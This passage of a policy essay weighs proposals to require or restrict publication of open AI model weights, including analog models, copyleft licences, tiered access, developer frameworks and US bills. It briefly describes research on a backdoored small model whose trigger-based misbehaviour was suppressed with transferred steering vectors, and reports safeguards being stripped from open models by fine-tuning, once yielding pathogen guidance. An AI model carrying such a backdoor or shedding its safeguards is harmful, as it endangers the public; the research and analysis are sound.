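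Real companies might lose less. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and still trained and published a better model three months later. Since Gold doesn't specify a licence, American companies could presumably demand a share of hosts' revenue, as Moonshot has tried to do. But Moonshot has had official encouragement in China, and its success doesn't show that investors would pay for the largest American training runs on the same terms.

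There is very little direct evidence of how publication affects investment. In a 2024 forum discussion, *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, one commenter guessed that publication, by creating excitement about AI, had only a small effect on investment, and wasn't sure whether that effect was positive or negative. The guess was about companies that publish by choice. A rule that stopped them from selling closed models would probably have a larger, negative effect.

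Even so, the rule would not slow everybody. The leading companies would have less money for their next models, but their competitors would get the current ones free. A laboratory a year behind could start from the leader's weights instead of training its own model from scratch. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, argues that open weights increase competition, which "spurs innovation" and lowers costs. If the letter is right, Gold's rule might delay the most advanced models but speed the spread and improvement of those just behind them.

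Whether a delay at the frontier would help depends on how dangerous the next models are and what people do with the extra time. Someone who thinks companies are building models faster than anyone can make them safe might accept slower progress in medicine in return for a delay. But Gold's rule would also take away the four to seven months that organisations now have to fix their security flaws before open models catch up with closed ones at hacking.

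In November 2026, the rule would have required OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. Anyone with enough computing power could then have removed its safeguards.

The best reply on Gold's behalf is that OpenAI could have chosen not to sell the model. A company that won't trust the public with a model's weights should perhaps hesitate to rely on filters, which hackers have already bypassed. But withholding such models would rule out a useful compromise, in which customers use a powerful model while its developer watches for abuse. It would also leave the decision to a company with a strong financial reason to judge its model safe, since Wren's maker, for example, would earn nothing from its $300 million model if it judged Wren too dangerous to release.

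### Publishing a small copy instead

Upadhyay and three colleagues, all at the AI company Martian, proposed a milder duty in October 2025. One to three months after releasing a frontier model, a laboratory would have to publish an "analog", a much smaller model built to resemble it. The laboratory would give the analog a similar design, train it on the same data, and then train it further on the large model's answers. It would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, with a general description of the data and enough documentation to repeat the work.

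The size limit is between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. For a model as big as Kimi K3, that means 14 billion to 140 billion parameters. Stored at four bits per weight, the smallest would take up 7 gigabytes, so a student could run it on a good laptop. Under the proposal, existing laws would define a frontier model, and compliance would be voluntary for the first year. After that, regulators could fine companies that didn't comply or temporarily stop them from releasing new models.

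The proposal argues that researchers can develop safety methods on small models and then use them on large ones. Its main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards or away from some behaviour. In one experiment, a group led by Oozeer, who is also an author of the proposal, used a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters with a hidden fault that made it misbehave when given a certain trigger. The group found a vector that suppressed the fault and trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100% to under 5%.

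In a second study, Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors made for the larger model. The group also found that models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters represent words in very similar ways, which is some reason to expect vectors to transfer to larger models too.

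But the biggest jump in these transfers was eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original. Translating a vector also requires access to the internals of both models, so outsiders could find a promising repair on the analog, but only the company could try it on the large model. The proposal doesn't require the company to try it or to report the result.

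The experiments also showed that researchers could transfer the means of controlling a behaviour they already knew about. The charity needs to find unknown faults, and the experiments did not show that outsiders could find a large model's unknown faults by studying a small one. If the analog treated foreign names worse than others, Wren might not, and a fair analog wouldn't prove that Wren was fair. The paper warns that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. The charity would learn more by sending its paired enquiries to the real service.

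Upadhyay and colleagues can reply that better research methods would eventually help everyone, including the charity. They count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models derived from Meta's LLaMA to test defences, get past safeguards or examine how models work, and they say several of the resulting tools later transferred to closed frontier models. This is good evidence that researchers use open weights when they have them, but they already have Qwen, Kimi and Muse Spark Open. An analog would be more useful than those only to the extent that it resembled the closed model, and how closely it would do so is the least certain part of the argument.

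The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This is probably too low. If two models learn from the same data, their training costs are roughly proportional to their sizes, so an analog 0.5–5% as large would cost about 0.5–5% as much. For Wren, that would be $1.5 million to $15 million. The paper acknowledges this relationship but says the company could reuse data and equipment from the original training. Reuse would save some work, but not the computing needed to train the second model. Even $15 million is far less than Wren's maker might lose under Gold's rule, so few companies would keep a profitable model off the market just to avoid this duty.

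A company might lose more if customers switched to the analog. The authors say analogs would be too weak to compete with the originals, but they also cite research in which much smaller versions of very large models lost less than 2% of their abilities. An analog that good would be a serious competitor, and it would probably have most of the original's dangerous abilities too. The authors note that Meta reported that publishing LLaMA did not measurably reduce its revenue from selling access to its models, but Meta made its money from advertising.

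Before release, the laboratory would have to check that the analog did not make misuse easier. The proposal doesn't say what should happen if the analog did. Regulators could recommend size limits and filters on the model's output, but people who run the weights themselves can remove a filter. Three months might also be too short to fix a serious problem. The rule would be safer if a regulator could accept a smaller analog, or none.

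### Waiting until a model is old

Upadhyay and colleagues compare their rule to the law on generic drugs, which lets other manufacturers copy a medicine after its patent expires. The comparison better fits a different rule, one that would let a company sell a closed model for a limited time and then require it to publish all of it. Nobody seems to have proposed such a law in detail, but some companies have done something similar voluntarily. Meta published version 1.2 of Muse Spark six weeks after releasing version 1.3, and xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4.

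The longer the company can wait before publishing, the less it loses. Suppose Wren's maker expects to sell its 100 trillion tokens evenly over a year. If it had to publish after six months, it could count on only 50 trillion tokens to pay for the training, so it would have to charge $7 per million instead of $4. If it could wait the full year, it would lose nothing and would have little reason to keep its best model internal, but the law would also do little to produce the slowdown that Gold wants.

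Outsiders would get the model late, but it could still be useful. If the law required the company to keep and publish every version it had sold, a tenant whom Wren had treated badly in March could test the same version the following year and use the results in a lawsuit. The published model would be much less useful to tenants dealing with Wren's successor.

Waiting also reduces the risk that publication adds if similar open models appear in the meantime. On recent trends, hackers could download something as good as Wren within a year anyway. But a duty would apply to every leading developer, including some that would otherwise never have published. If the law had forced them all to publish, legislators couldn't argue that each release was harmless because the others were already public. And the first open model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would add a great deal of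 risk even if it were three years old. A delayed duty would therefore still need an exception for dangerous models.

A law could make companies publish a model when they retire it rather than on a fixed date. A business that had built its products on Wren could then run Wren itself instead of switching to another model. But Wren's maker could avoid publishing indefinitely by leaving Wren on sale at a very high price, and a fixed date would be harder to avoid. Storing old models is not much of an obstacle. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, though it did not promise to publish them.

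### Publication as the price of training data

Governments that publish their own software often argue that taxpayers have already paid for it. Some writers make a similar argument about AI models, which learn from text and code that millions of people wrote. SourceHut (2026), a company that hosts open-source projects, complains that AI developers ignore the licences on this work, charge for what their models produce and "give little back". In *LLMs Must be of The Commons* (rhea.art), the artist Rhea Myers defends training on other people's work but says the resulting models must belong to everyone. Myers does not think copyright licences can achieve this and says nobody knows of another way.

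Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, has a way of requiring publication that works on a small scale. It works with developers who want to train models on its collection only if they release the model under an open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it (Software Heritage, 2023). They must also identify exactly which code they used and, where possible, let authors remove their work before training begins. Hugging Face, ServiceNow and Nvidia used the archive to build a programming model called StarCoder2, which Software Heritage welcomed as the first to follow these conditions. But a company that dislikes the conditions can collect much of the same code from other websites.

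Other proposals would apply only if a company had broken the law. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that authors could sue Anthropic for downloading and keeping pirated books. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

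The Free Software Foundation (FSF) holds a copyright in a biography of its founder, Richard Stallman, that apparently appeared in Anthropic's training data. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the foundation as saying that the right thing to do is to share the complete model and training inputs with every user. The FSF had not sued, but Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports that the foundation would request "user freedom as compensation" if it took part in a copyright lawsuit and found its licence violated.

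The privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff has suggested a harsher penalty, according to a summary by the news site Best of AI. He would put models trained on unlawfully obtained data into the public domain, because he argues that large companies treat fines as a business expense. He opposes deleting the models because he says retraining them would harm the environment. Hanff planned to lobby in Brussels for changes to the law, but this penalty is also one writer's proposal.

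Losing control of a valuable model would frighten a company more than most fines. But it would be an odd remedy for the people whose work or data the company had misused. A novelist would get no money, and anyone could then run a model that might compete with her or reproduce passages from her book. If the company had trained on private messages, publication could further expose the people who wrote them, which is a serious problem for a proposal meant to protect privacy. And if the model were dangerous, a penalty meant for the company would harm the public.

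Companies could also avoid the penalty by buying the books they train on. That would be good for authors, but outsiders would learn nothing about the models. A company would have to publish only after a court found that it had been careless or dishonest, which could take years.

A duty triggered by training on any public text would apply much more widely. Every leading language model learns from such text, so the duty would cover the same companies as Gold's rule and have the same effects on investment and misuse. Its justification would be different, though, and wouldn't necessarily require publication, because companies could repay the public in money. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposes a fee of $0.001 for every word that AI generates, shared equally among the public, which at the time would have paid each person a couple of hundred dollars a year.

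That rate now looks far too high. Kimi K3 costs about $15 per million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, and the fee on those words would be $750. A much lower fee could still compensate people without the release of a dangerous model, but it would not help the charity examine Wren.

### Copyleft licences

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a work, but people who distribute a changed version must offer it on the same terms. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system, is a copyleft licence for software. Creative Commons, whose licences cover Wikipedia and many other works, calls the same condition "share-alike". Copyleft depends on copyright. Someone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work and can be liable for infringement.

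A copyleft licence on a programmer's code could force Wren's maker to publish Wren only if the maker needed permission to train on the code, Wren counts as a changed version of the code under the licence, and the maker has distributed Wren.

The first condition fails in the United States if training is fair use. An Anthropic lawyer said that the 2025 ruling "remains the law today" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it came from a single trial court, and another judge has suggested that authors might win if they could prove that AI-generated substitutes were damaging their market. In the European Union, developers can rely on exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) concludes that if these exceptions take priority, developers can train on Creative Commons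 material without accepting its share-alike terms.

Szkalej and Senftleben also describe a way round the problem. Authors could reserve their rights, as EU law allows, then offer a licence that permits training only if the developer shares the resulting model. The developer would then need the licence, which could say expressly that it covers the model.

It is much less clear that existing licences cover models. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) says nobody can honestly claim it is settled law that a model trained on GPL code must itself be under the GPL. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum trained a tiny model to memorise and repeat Linux code, then released it under a permissive licence. That model looks like little more than a copy of the code in another format. Wren is a harder case because it may have learned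 from the same code but be unable to repeat most of it.

Another difficulty is that copyleft's share-alike condition applies only when a developer distributes the work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that a developer who keeps a model in-house and uses it only to run a service does not trigger the condition. Anthropic and OpenAI run their leading models this way. Ordinary copyleft would therefore impose conditions on Moonshot, which already publishes its models, but not on the closed companies. A new licence could count an online service as distribution, as the Affero version of the GPL already does for some software.

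*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence written for AI. Programmers would attach it to their code, and its obligations would extend to any generative model trained on that code. Developers would have to make the model's architecture and training data freely available, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. This would help the charity more than Gold's rule in one respect, because the charity could search the training data. But the researchers think the licence would be lawful only if training is not fair use, according to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. They also accept that open AI carries a higher risk of misuse and say other regulation would be essential.

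Even an enforceable licence might not lead to many more published models, because a company could leave the licensed code out of its training data or use older versions that programmers had already released on easier terms. A few projects may be too important to leave out, but most are replaceable. A company that used everything might be unable to comply, because the GPL version that covers Linux and the share-alike licence that covers Wikipedia each require changed versions to stay under their own terms. A model that counted as a changed version of both might not be lawful to distribute.

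Copyleft has more organised support than Gold's rule or analog models, since the free-software movement has relied on it for decades. AI developers show less interest in it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 models it examined had permissive licences, which let others build closed products on them. The paper also says that copyright probably does not protect weights, because it requires a human author, though no court has settled the question. If weights are unprotected, a developer that released its weights under a copyleft licence might be unable to use copyright to enforce it against a company that fine-tuned them and kept the result private.

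## How would openness by default with exceptions work?

Under openness by default, a company that wants to keep its weights private has to justify doing so, as Swiss federal authorities must with their own source code. This matters because evidence about a model's danger will often be inconclusive. In that case Wren's maker would have to publish the weights, whereas it would have to keep them private under a rule that made it justify publication.

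A law must also specify how strong the proof has to be. Suppose the evidence suggests a 10% chance that publishing Wren would cause serious harm. The company would have to publish if it had to prove that such harm was more likely than not in order to withhold Wren, but it could not publish if it first had to prove that the chance was below 1%.

The burden of proof also affects how hard a company looks for danger. Under openness by default, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to search for dangers and perhaps exaggerate them. Moonshot usually wants to publish, so if it had to prove its models safe before publishing them, it would have a reason to stop testing once the results looked good. Either rule would work better with outside testers. Openness by default also needs a list of accepted reasons for withholding a model. If lost revenue were on the list, nearly every closed model would qualify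 for an exception.

Existing proposals and policies place the burden in different places.

| Design | Who must show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department advice, 2024 | The government must show that a restriction is justified | The company may publish |
| Özcan and colleagues' tiers | The developer must show that a powerful model is safe enough | Only vetted researchers get access, or nobody does |
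| Tse and colleagues' zones | The developer must show that even altered copies would be acceptable | The developer restricts or delays the release |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | The developer must show more as the model gets stronger | The strongest models stay private |

All four are about when a company may publish. None would require OpenAI to release a harmless model it preferred to keep private, so a legislature that wanted full openness by default would have to add that requirement.

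### Monitoring first and restricting later

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, took on the work and received more than 330 public comments, according to Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. In July 2024, the agency advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

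NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options. Restricting the publication of weights might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states. But it would hinder safety research, could drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Leaving the market alone, or subsidising open models, would burden developers least but leave officials poorly informed about new dangers. Monitoring would cost the government a lot but would give officials time to learn and let them aim any later restriction at a specific risk.

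NTIA chose monitoring, and its *Recommendations* describes how that would work. Officials would first list specific risks and choose an early warning sign, a threshold and some possible responses for each. For hacking, the sign might be the share of simulated company networks that the best closed models can break into, and the threshold might be half. Officials would then compare the latest evidence with the threshold. If a model's marginal risks substantially outweighed its benefits, they could limit access to the weights or take other steps, such as controlling the materials needed to make a weapon.

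The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. A restriction works best during that time. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models, and to require them where it had the authority, since those models show what open ones may soon be able to do.

NTIA also warned against relying on a model's size. Biden's order defined powerful models partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. But Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, so a rule based on size would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

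NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones. It said restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk", which put the burden of proof on the government. A month later, California's legislature took a different approach and passed SB 1047. Meyer and Tsang explain that the bill would have required developers of very large models to guard against unsafe modifications and to be able to shut the models down, even though no one had yet shown that the models caused harm. It was unclear how the developer of a downloadable model could prevent unsafe modifications. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

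The federal government did not follow NTIA's plan consistently. NTIA had said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI has since tested several open models, which is part of the plan's first step. But MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, found that the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review apparently left such models out. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that what the government should do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention".

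The lag between closed and open models may also have become too short for the plan. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in hacking was four to seven months. NTIA's report alone took nine months. A government would need to agree on its thresholds and responses in advance, because it would probably be too late to start when a closed model reveals a danger.

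### Tiers of access

Once a model is powerful enough to worry about, Özcan and colleagues would make the developer show that releasing it is safe enough. Public bodies such as AISI would first develop tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Wren's maker would then test Wren against specific threats and might present the results as a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the release is safe enough.

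If Wren fell below the thresholds, anyone could download it. Özcan and colleagues think open release may remain appropriate for most systems. If Wren exceeded a threshold but would clearly help scientists, the company could give copies only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with its volunteers' health data. Or it could keep the weights and let researchers experiment in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. If no form of release was safe, the company would not release Wren.

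Common thresholds are meant partly to stop companies from treating similar models very differently. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. R1 may have been less dangerous, since general tests don't measure knowledge of weapons, or DeepSeek may have been less careful. Without a shared test, the public could not tell which was true.

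The tier for vetted downloads is the weakest part of the proposal. One careless or dishonest recipient can make a restricted release public, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. A sandbox suits dangerous models better because the weights never leave the company, but researchers can do only what the company's system allows.

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to the public institutes, whose priorities differ between countries. They also admit that future models may become too capable for any tier to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and they accept that result as responsible. But if this happened often, openness by default would mostly apply to models that nobody was worried about.

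### Zones for developers

Developers can follow the framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, without waiting for a law. Zhipu wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In its six stages, a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, reduces it, and assigns responsibility for the process.

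To set a threshold, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could cope with the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors create more danger than society can absorb. Wren might therefore be too dangerous to publish in January but acceptable in July, once hospitals have fixed their security flaws. This approach makes sense in principle, but a company can't easily judge how prepared a whole society is. An open model also reaches every country at once, including the least prepared.

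The framework sets lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones because developers lose control of open models once they release them. It also requires more testing for more capable models. A model far less capable than the best closed models needs only a simplified evaluation, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

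The developer then assigns the model to a green, yellow or red zone. A model is green if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone had removed its safeguards or retrained it to do harm. The developer can publish a green model in full, gives a yellow one a restricted or gradual release, and suspends the release of a red one. If a published model later turns out to be red, only others can respond, for example by removing copies from download sites or strengthening defences.

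The framework's main example of a gradual release is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained the model to find security flaws and would delay the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks would have been enough to repair some of them, but probably not to write and install thousands of repairs. The example shows that a company can delay a release voluntarily, but not that following the framework would produce the right delay, since Zhipu published GLM-5.3 before the framework came out and then helped write the framework.

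In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that comes closer to a default with exceptions. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company tests each model without the filters it uses in its own service. It then assigns the model one of three levels for each of cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

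A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model can be released once it passes the relevant safety tests. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. DeepSeek will publish a model that matches the best closed models only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below its own limits, or "red lines".

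One problem is that the comparison changes over time. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, some of DeepSeek's models will fall into the lowest level without becoming any safer. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that produced the tiered proposal, criticises a similar approach to an earlier release as a "moving target" without external oversight. DeepSeek also judges its own evidence. *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu, 2026) reports that approval comes from an ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but the company keeps its record of the safety margin internally, so the public can't check whether DeepSeek has met the burden it set itself.

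### Publish now or wait for a test?

A simple calculation shows when it is worth delaying a release to get better evidence. Suppose that publishing Wren would bring the public benefits of 100 a year for five years, in millions of dollars. There is a 10% chance that Wren is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause an extra loss of 6,000. The average value of publishing now is:

5 × 100 − 0.10 × 6,000 = 500 − 600 = −100

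So publishing now is worse than never publishing, which is worth zero. But the company could also spend a year testing Wren and publish it only if it passes. A perfect test would approve the model in the 90% of cases where it is safe, and four years of benefits would remain:

0.90 × 400 = 360

Now suppose the test misses half of the dangerous cases. It approves Wren 95% of the time, made up of the 90% in which Wren is safe and another 5% in which it is dangerous:

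0.95 × 400 − 0.05 × 6,000 = 380 − 300 = 80

The table repeats the calculation for a 1% chance of danger.

| Choice | Value at a 10% chance of danger | Value at a 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −100 | 440 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 360 | 396 |
| Wait a year for a test that misses half the dangerous cases | 80 | 368 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

At 10%, waiting is much better than publishing now, even if the test is poor. At 1%, publishing now is better than waiting for a perfect test, because the benefits lost over the year outweigh the danger the test would avoid.

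Waiting is valuable at 10% because nobody can undo a release. Suppose the company could recall every copy after a year, before any harm occurred. It could publish immediately, collect the first year's benefits of 100, and keep Wren available for another four years if it proved safe. That would be worth 100 + 360, or 460, so there would be no reason to wait. A company with a closed model is closer to this position.

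The value of waiting also depends heavily on the test. If the test missed more than about 64% of dangerous models, waiting would be worse than never publishing. If it missed all of them, waiting would be worth −200, worse than publishing immediately, because the company would lose a year of benefits and still release the dangerous model. If the test caught every dangerous model but wrongly rejected a fifth of the safe ones, the value of waiting would fall from 360 to 288.

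Nobody knows how many dangerous models existing tests would miss, but there is reason to doubt that most of these tests are good enough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. A law that imposed a year's delay without requiring better tests could therefore have serious drawbacks while preventing little harm.

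The chance of danger is even harder to estimate. With these figures, waiting for a perfect test is better than publishing now if the chance exceeds about 1.8%. Two experts who agree on everything else could still recommend opposite decisions because one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 3%. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even with perfect predictions of what models will be able to do.

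The example also leaves out things that could change the answer. It assumes that nobody benefits from Wren during the test, but the company could sell access to it as a monitored service. If that provided 60 of the first year's benefit of 100 without causing harm, waiting for a perfect test at a 1% chance of danger would be worth 456, slightly more than publishing now. A service could not provide all the benefits of publication, such as a private copy for the hospital. Models also go out of date quickly, so the first year's benefits may be much larger than the fifth's, and waiting would then lose more of the total.

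If a competitor publishes a similar model during the year, releasing Wren will add less benefit and less danger. If hospitals use the year to fix their systems, the possible loss will shrink. An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A government might refuse to accept a small chance of thousands of deaths in return for cheaper software, even if the average were positive.

### Would open models always be behind?

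The main objection to these precautions is that open models would always be older than the best closed ones, because developers could publish only models they understand well, and the newest are always the least understood. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies. The paper proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures could include checks on orders for synthetic DNA or better defences against hacking.

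DeepSeek's policy shows how the problem could arise. Catching up with the most advanced closed models in one of the listed dangerous capabilities subjects a model to the heaviest burden of proof.

Some of the objection's evidence is now out of date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers said that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. Since then, AISI has repeatedly recorded open models breaking into simulated company networks. The article's other concern was that American developers were agreeing to publish only weaker models. Moonshot has since published a model that beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index, so caution at some companies has not kept open models far behind.

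AI Frontiers would still accept outside testing before release, sharing the results with bodies such as CAISI, and a written explanation of the decision. These measures are much of what the tiered proposals ask for. The main disagreement is over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the company publish, while Özcan and colleagues would limit access until someone had shown that a wider release was safe.

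Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes its models, offers a reply in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper proposes repeatedly choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" while helping society strengthen its defences. Under this approach, withholding a model is temporary. Wren might start as a monitored service, go to security researchers a month later, and become public once hospitals have had time to fix the flaws it can exploit.

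This answers the fear that the public would never get the strongest models, but it doesn't fully answer the fear of being behind. If companies hold back every open model for six months, the best open model will always be about six months older than it could have been, which would disadvantage anyone who needs the strongest models.

Temporary exceptions can also become permanent if nobody has to review them. A law could give the company, say, six months to test the model, after which the exception would expire unless the company produced new evidence of danger. Six months might be reasonable for hacking, since AISI can run useful tests within weeks and defenders can repair software. But the tests for biological weapons are much weaker and a vaccine could take years, so automatic expiry could force a company to publish a model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

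## Should a government be able to stop a release?

In 2026, American legislators paid little attention to making companies publish their models and much more to stopping them from doing so. Their bills differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Suppose Wren's maker plans to post the weights next Monday. If the company needs a licence, it has to wait until an official approves, so an understaffed office can delay the release for months without objecting to it. If officials have only a veto, the company can go ahead on Monday unless they object first. If they have only an emergency power, they must also show that the danger is severe and imminent to block the release.

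### How the dispute began

In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington began discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, found the arguments for these limits almost identical to the earlier arguments for banning TikTok. He also reported that the Trump administration had considered restricting open-weight models.

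Nvidia organised a letter in reply, dated July 24. Its signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead. The letter never mentions China, although the proposals that provoked it were about Chinese models.

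By August, more than 250 companies and organisations had signed the letter. Many of them, including chip makers, cloud hosts and businesses such as DoorDash that run open models, profit when other people's models are free. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but did within days after their absence attracted attention. Signing committed them to little, since the letter contains no request for anyone to publish a model.

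Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted all sufficiently capable models tested. Masnick replied that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, was asking for a ban on everything that makes such models good.

### Can a test amount to a ban?

Whether Masnick is right depends on what a model has to do to pass. Suppose a regulator requires Wren to keep refusing to help hackers even after someone has fine-tuned it. No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so every open model with serious hacking ability would fail. A closed model with the same ability could pass because its maker controls the fine-tuning. The test would therefore ban capable open models, even though it applied to everyone.

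Now suppose the regulator removes Wren's safeguards and measures how much more it can do that is dangerous than the models people can already download. Most models would pass this test because they are no better at anything dangerous than those models. The few that failed would be the ones whose publication would give people dangerous capabilities they couldn't already download.

MacCarthy addresses the opposite complaint, that testing open models is pointless because criminals will use altered copies. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is a good reason not to rely on tests of a model as released, but the complaint doesn't apply to tests of an altered copy, which OpenAI carried out for gpt-oss.

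Even a well-designed test would affect open and closed developers differently. If Wren fails as a closed service, its maker can tighten the filters and try again, but if it fails as a download, filters won't help, and the company may have to retrain the model or keep it private. A law could spare universities the cost of testing by covering only very capable models or by paying for the tests. Open developers would still have fewer ways to fix a failure, because of the loss of control that the letter describes.

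### What the bills would do

An early bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", a point other bills leave to interpretation. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, developers would have to go through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying a covered system, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day if they deployed it without complying.

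By September 2026, a group of senators was negotiating a broader measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. It would also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people.

Three more bills were under discussion by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

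| Bill | Who assesses the model | What has to happen before release | When the government can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The company publishes its own report | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The company gets approval | Before every covered release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model passes through testing and meets federal standards | When a release looks unacceptably dangerous |

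Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the six sponsors as three Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues say the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

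The July version's emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The two orders could hold Wren back for 135 days if issued consecutively. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

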